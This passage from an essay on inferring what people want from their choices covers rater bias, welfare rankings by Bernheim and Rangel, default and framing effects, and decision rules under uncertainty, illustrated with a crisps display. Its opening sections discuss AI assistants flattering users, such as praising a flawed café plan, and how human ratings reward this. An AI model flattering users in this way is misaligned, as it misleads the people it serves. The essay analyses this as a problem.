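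The experimenters also knew what each shop customer was supposed to want, because they had assigned the requirements. Most conversations lack this advantage, such as when someone asks whether to leave a partner. A simulator would have to predict what would happen to both people, and the rater would still have to decide which consequences matter.

### Three faults that look alike

In the café example, support for the praise fell from 60 to 40 percent. At least three faults in the ratings could explain this:

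- *Missing information*: the raters didn't notice that the plan left out the rent.
- *Bias*: they noticed, but the pleasure of being praised swayed them against the answer they would rather have had.
- *A mismatch between words and wants*: they wanted encouragement and still do, but a month later they say they would have preferred criticism, because that sounds more mature.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) notes that what people say they want from an AI may differ from what they prefer when they use one. If so, the immediate rating is the accurate one, and a developer who replaces it with one given later makes the assistant worse for its users.

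New tests could separate the three. The table gives the share preferring praise if one fault were responsible for the entire change.

| Fault | Asked at once, after a reminder about the rent | Interviewed a day later, with no new facts | Privately choosing an assistant to keep a day later, with no new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Bias | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Mismatch | 60% | 40% | 60% |

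Real groups of raters will be mixed. The private choice is also less decisive than it looks, since people may keep a flattering assistant because they have become attached to it. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month with the friendly versions raised people's stated intention to seek AI companionship by about 6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with the cold versions. Deciding whether to treat that intention as a preference or as a product of the exposure requires a normative assumption.

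When the problem is *missing information*, developers can have experts or fact-checking tools examine an answer before anyone rates it, or have people rate it later if its consequences will show what was wrong. Only an independent check will work when people adopt a false belief and never find out.

Giving raters more facts does little to correct *bias*, because biased raters already have the facts. Developers can instead delay the rating, or ask about immediate appeal and lasting value separately. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), raters ranked the same six answers twice, once by what the person asking would most want right now and once by what would help in the longer run. A developer could train on the second ranking and use the first to measure how much comfort alone affects ratings. But the second ranking is still a forecast, so raters need to know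 the relevant facts.

The remedy for a *mismatch* is to let people choose and to respect their choice. OpenAI's plan to offer several default personalities addresses a mismatch but not bias, because someone swayed by praise in each conversation may also pick the personality that praises most.

Laboratories now also rely on written principles. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to block a launch if a model behaved badly, even if trial users liked the model. According to Sharma and colleagues, developers often train on artificial examples generated from written principles, although human feedback remains central. In their test, choosing the answers that a standard preference model scored highest did not change the share of answers that encouraged users to hand over their judgment.

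Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) object in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that training on principles still mostly evaluates one answer at a time, and so misses effects that build up over months. Studies that follow users for that long are expensive, and it is hard to tell which changes came from the assistant. They also warn of paternalism, since people and cultures disagree about what a good life is. A rule against empty praise would help the café owner who forgot the rent, but it would lead to a worse answer for one who has budgeted for it and wants encouragement the night before opening.

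## Acting when several readings remain

Before anyone knows which reading of people's behavior is right, a developer has to release some version of an assistant, and a shopkeeper has to either cover the crisps or leave them on display. Listing every preference that fits the data doesn't settle what to do. Kim and colleagues note that a program that picks any one reward from such a list may pick one that scores everything equally.

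### Ranking only what choices agree on

The most cautious rule comes from Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*. It is the general form of the partial ranking in the mug example, and it counts $x$ as better than $y$ only if the person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available:

$$x\,P^*\,y \iff y \notin C(X,d)\ \text{ for every } (X,d) \in G \text{ with } x, y \in X$$

Here $X$ is the set of options and $d$ is an *ancillary condition*, a circumstance that may affect the choice but that the analyst considers irrelevant to how good the options are. $C(X,d)$ contains the options the person is willing to choose, and $G$ contains the situations whose choices the analyst trusts. Bernheim and Rangel prove that the ranking has no cycles and never places another available option above one the person chose in a trusted situation. Any other rule with this second property ranks fewer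 pairs of options.

The rule doesn't rank buying the crisps against walking past, because the person did each on some evenings with the display in view and some with it covered. Discarding the evenings with the display in view still doesn't produce a ranking, because the person bought on two of the ten covered evenings. The analyst must also assume that those two purchases were slips, and then walking past ranks above buying.

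Bernheim and Rangel want outside evidence for such exclusions, preferably evidence that the person misperceived the options. In their example, American visitors to Britain look left before stepping into the road and are hit by traffic from the right, but nobody concludes that the visitors wanted to be hit. Bernheim and Rangel defend their hot-mode model of addiction in the same way, citing evidence from neuroscience that cues disrupt the brain's forecasts of reward.

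For the crisps, this test may lead to the opposite exclusion. Someone looking at the display can see exactly what is for sale, while a cloth over it could make them overlook the crisps. Without evidence that the display distorts the person's judgment, an analyst who applied the test strictly might discard the evenings when it was covered, treat the three refusals with the display in view as slips, and conclude that the person prefers to buy.

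Calling the display an ancillary condition is itself an assumption. Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger as part of what makes food worth having, rather than as an ancillary condition. If the display works like hunger, crisps bought in front of it are a different good from crisps bought when it is covered, so the choices don't conflict.

### Learning from people who choose consistently

Other people's choices may help. *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2020) studies *frames*, features of a decision that affect choices but not preferences. In the paper's example, a company wants to use its customers' data, and each customer is randomly assigned either an opt-in or an opt-out policy. Under the opt-in policy, 40 percent allow the company to use their data, and under the opt-out policy, 65 percent do.

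| Type of customer | Must opt in | Must opt out | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always allows | Allows | Allows | 40% |
| Never allows | Refuses | Refuses | 35% |
| Follows the default | Refuses | Allows | 25% |

The company can't tell which type a particular customer is, but it can work out the shares. Anyone who allows the use of their data when the default is refusal has gone against the default, and so has anyone who refuses when the default is permission. If defaults never push people the opposite way, these customers would have made the same choice under either policy. Among them, the share who prefer to allow it is

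$$\frac{0.40}{0.40 + 0.35} \approx 0.53$$

This calculation assumes that consistent choices reveal preferences. To extend the result to the other 25 percent, the company must also assume that people who follow the default have the same preferences, on average, as people who don't. Goldin and Reck call this condition *consistency independence* and expect it to fail often. For example, if opting out takes effort, people who care strongly about privacy will be more likely to bother than people who mildly prefer to share. Without the condition, the company knows only that between 40 and 65 percent of all customers prefer to share.

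Suppose a shop covers its crisps display for a random half of 1,000 customers, and 70 percent buy crisps when the display is in view but only 20 percent when it is covered. If the display never puts anyone off, 20 percent of customers would buy either way and 30 percent would buy in neither case. Of these consistent customers, 40 percent prefer crisps. The other 50 percent of customers would buy only with the display in view, so the share of all customers who prefer crisps could be anywhere from 20 to 70 percent.

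A bias that acts in both situations would make even the figure for consistent customers unreliable. If the smell of the shop sets off cravings whether or not the display is covered, some people who always buy would prefer not to. The person in the original example responds to the display, so they resemble the half of customers the method reveals least about. At best, data on other customers gives the analyst a rough idea of how likely each reading is.

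### Weighing the readings

An analyst with such probabilities can compare the expected results of covering the display. Buying is worth −1.39 on the earlier estimates, except in the changed-wants reading with the display in view, where it is worth +0.85. For simplicity, we treat walking past as worth 0 in both situations and ignore any hidden reasons behind the random variation in choices. The table gives the average value per evening.

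| | Impulse reading | Changed-wants reading |
|---|---|---|
| Display in view (buys on 70% of evenings) | −0.97 | +0.59 |
| Display covered (buys on 20% of evenings) | −0.28 | −0.28 |
| Effect of covering it | +0.69 | −0.87 |

If $p$ is the probability of the impulse reading, covering is better on average when

$$0.69\,p > 0.87\,(1-p), \quad\text{that is, when } p > 0.56$$

An analyst who can't settle on a probability needs a different rule. One option is to minimize the worst regret (the shortfall from the best action). Another is to choose the action whose worst result is least bad. These two cautious rules disagree:

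| Rule | Display in view | Display covered | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average value, with $p = 0.5$ | −0.19 | −0.28 | Leave in view |
| Smallest worst regret | 0.69 | 0.87 | Leave in view |
| Least bad worst result | −0.97 | −0.28 | Cover |

Naik and Reck (2024), in *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, derive versions of the first and last rules. They treat one person's possible preferences much as a government treats citizens with competing interests. Their cautious planner considers a range of plausible probabilities and judges each policy by the least favorable one. Here, the planner covers the display if any plausible value of $p$ is above 0.56. A cautious planner leans toward covering because its value is the same in both readings, while the value of leaving the display in view depends on which reading is right.

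Pension plans raise the same problem. Many employees stay with whatever contribution their employer sets by default, as if changing it were very costly. Goldin and Reck (2022) show in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity* that the best default depends on whether this reluctance is a preference or a mistake. The employer should choose a default that few people will want to change if it is a preference, but should get people to choose for themselves if it is a mistake. In a 2018 draft, Goldin and Reck estimated that pushing employees to choose was better only if the real cost of switching was less than 6 to 9 percent of the apparent cost, or about \$120 to \$180. Naik and Reck find that uncertainty about how much of the cost is real favors the moderate default, because an extreme one does great harm if the cost is real.

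### How fragile the threshold is

The threshold of 0.56 depends on treating the variation in choices as error. If the variation instead reflects hidden reasons, as economists usually assume, then the two purchases on covered evenings were sensible, and an impulse does more harm because it also overrides good reasons for walking past. Covering the display now gains 1.01 if the impulse reading is correct and loses 0.98 if the other is. The threshold falls to about 0.49, and covering now has a slightly smaller worst-case regret than leaving the display uncovered.

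Setting the value of walking past to 0 in both situations matters even more. Choices show only the difference in value between buying and walking past on a given evening, so they can't show whether the person is better off with the display in view. If the display creates a craving that is unpleasant to resist, walking past it might be worth −2 and buying −1.15, as in an earlier example. Leaving it in view is then worth −1.41 per evening, compared with −0.28 for covering it, so covering is better under both readings. This holds whenever seeing the display lowers the value of both options by more than 0.87. If people enjoy looking at the display, setting the value to 0 instead understates the value of leaving it in view.

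Naik and Reck state that such a comparison requires a baseline situation in which the person is equally well off whichever preference is the true one, and in which extra money is worth the same under each. For the crisps, a covered display is a natural baseline, since the two readings agree about it. The analyst could then ask how much the person would pay to keep the display covered, or to have it uncovered. This still assumes that a euro is worth the same to the person under both readings, which purchases alone can't confirm.

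### Finding out before deciding

Finding out more can be worth a good deal when the probabilities are close to even. At $p = 0.5$, knowing the right reading would improve the expected result by 0.35 per evening. An answer that is right four times in five would still improve it by 0.19. A shopkeeper who sees the same customer every day would gain this repeatedly, so an awkward question can be worth asking.

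*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) discusses a legal basis for asking users. A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a doctor, must act with loyalty and care toward someone who depends on them. The paper lists duties that legal scholars have proposed for AI assistants, including asking users for enough input and avoiding conflicts of interest. The shopkeeper has an obvious conflict of interest, because the shop profits from the reading in which the customer really wants crisps.

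Asking people what they want still requires judgment, because the answer may depend on when they are asked. Bernheim and Rangel consider letting people choose which of their own choices should count. But if someone wants one thing in advance and another in the moment, any decision about which should prevail also has to be made in advance, so it can't be a neutral test of whether advance choices are the better guide. The shopkeeper should therefore ask both in the morning and in front of the display. If the person wants the display covered both times, the shopkeeper has little reason to hesitate.

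A *reversible trial* gives the person some experience to judge from. The shopkeeper could cover the display for two weeks, leave it in view for two, and then ask which arrangement to keep. Whether the person asks for the display back is useful evidence, but purchase counts during the trial are not, because both readings predict the same numbers. If covering the display was wrong, the loss is limited to about 12 points over the two weeks, by the earlier figures.

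An *optional commitment* leaves the decision to each person. Suppose a shopping app has 100 customers like this one, and the impulse reading is true of half of them. Hiding the crisps from everyone loses about 9 points per evening in total. If the app instead offers to hide them, and 60 percent of the impulsive customers accept but only 20 percent of the others do, the total gain is about 12 points. Because many people still choose wrongly, the commitment should be easy to cancel after a short delay, and the app should repeat the offer occasionally.

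### Whether anyone should intervene

An anti-paternalist would object to the whole calculation. The customer is an adult who knows what crisps are and hasn't asked for help. A shopkeeper who covers the display because an impulse seems 60 percent likely is acting on a guess about someone else's mind, and may be presenting his own views about snacks as the customer's. Sugden would have him offer opportunities and leave people responsible for how they use them. Bernheim and Rangel are less strict and allow for overriding choices made with impaired understanding, as in dementia. But they complain that people who propose to improve on others' choices often don't state their assumptions about which choices to trust.

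The usual reply is that leaving the display up is also a choice, and one that influences the customer. Somebody put the crisps there, probably to sell more of them, and the customer buys them on 70 percent of evenings as a result. The shop has to have some layout, and the current one isn't neutral just because it came first.

This reply works better for some interventions than for others. Covering the display leaves the crisps on sale at the same price, so a customer who wants them can still ask. Refusing to serve the customer takes away an option, and the need for some shop layout doesn't justify the refusal. The reply also doesn't entitle the shopkeeper to decide what is good for the customer. He could accept responsibility for the layout and still choose it by asking customers what they want to see when they come in.
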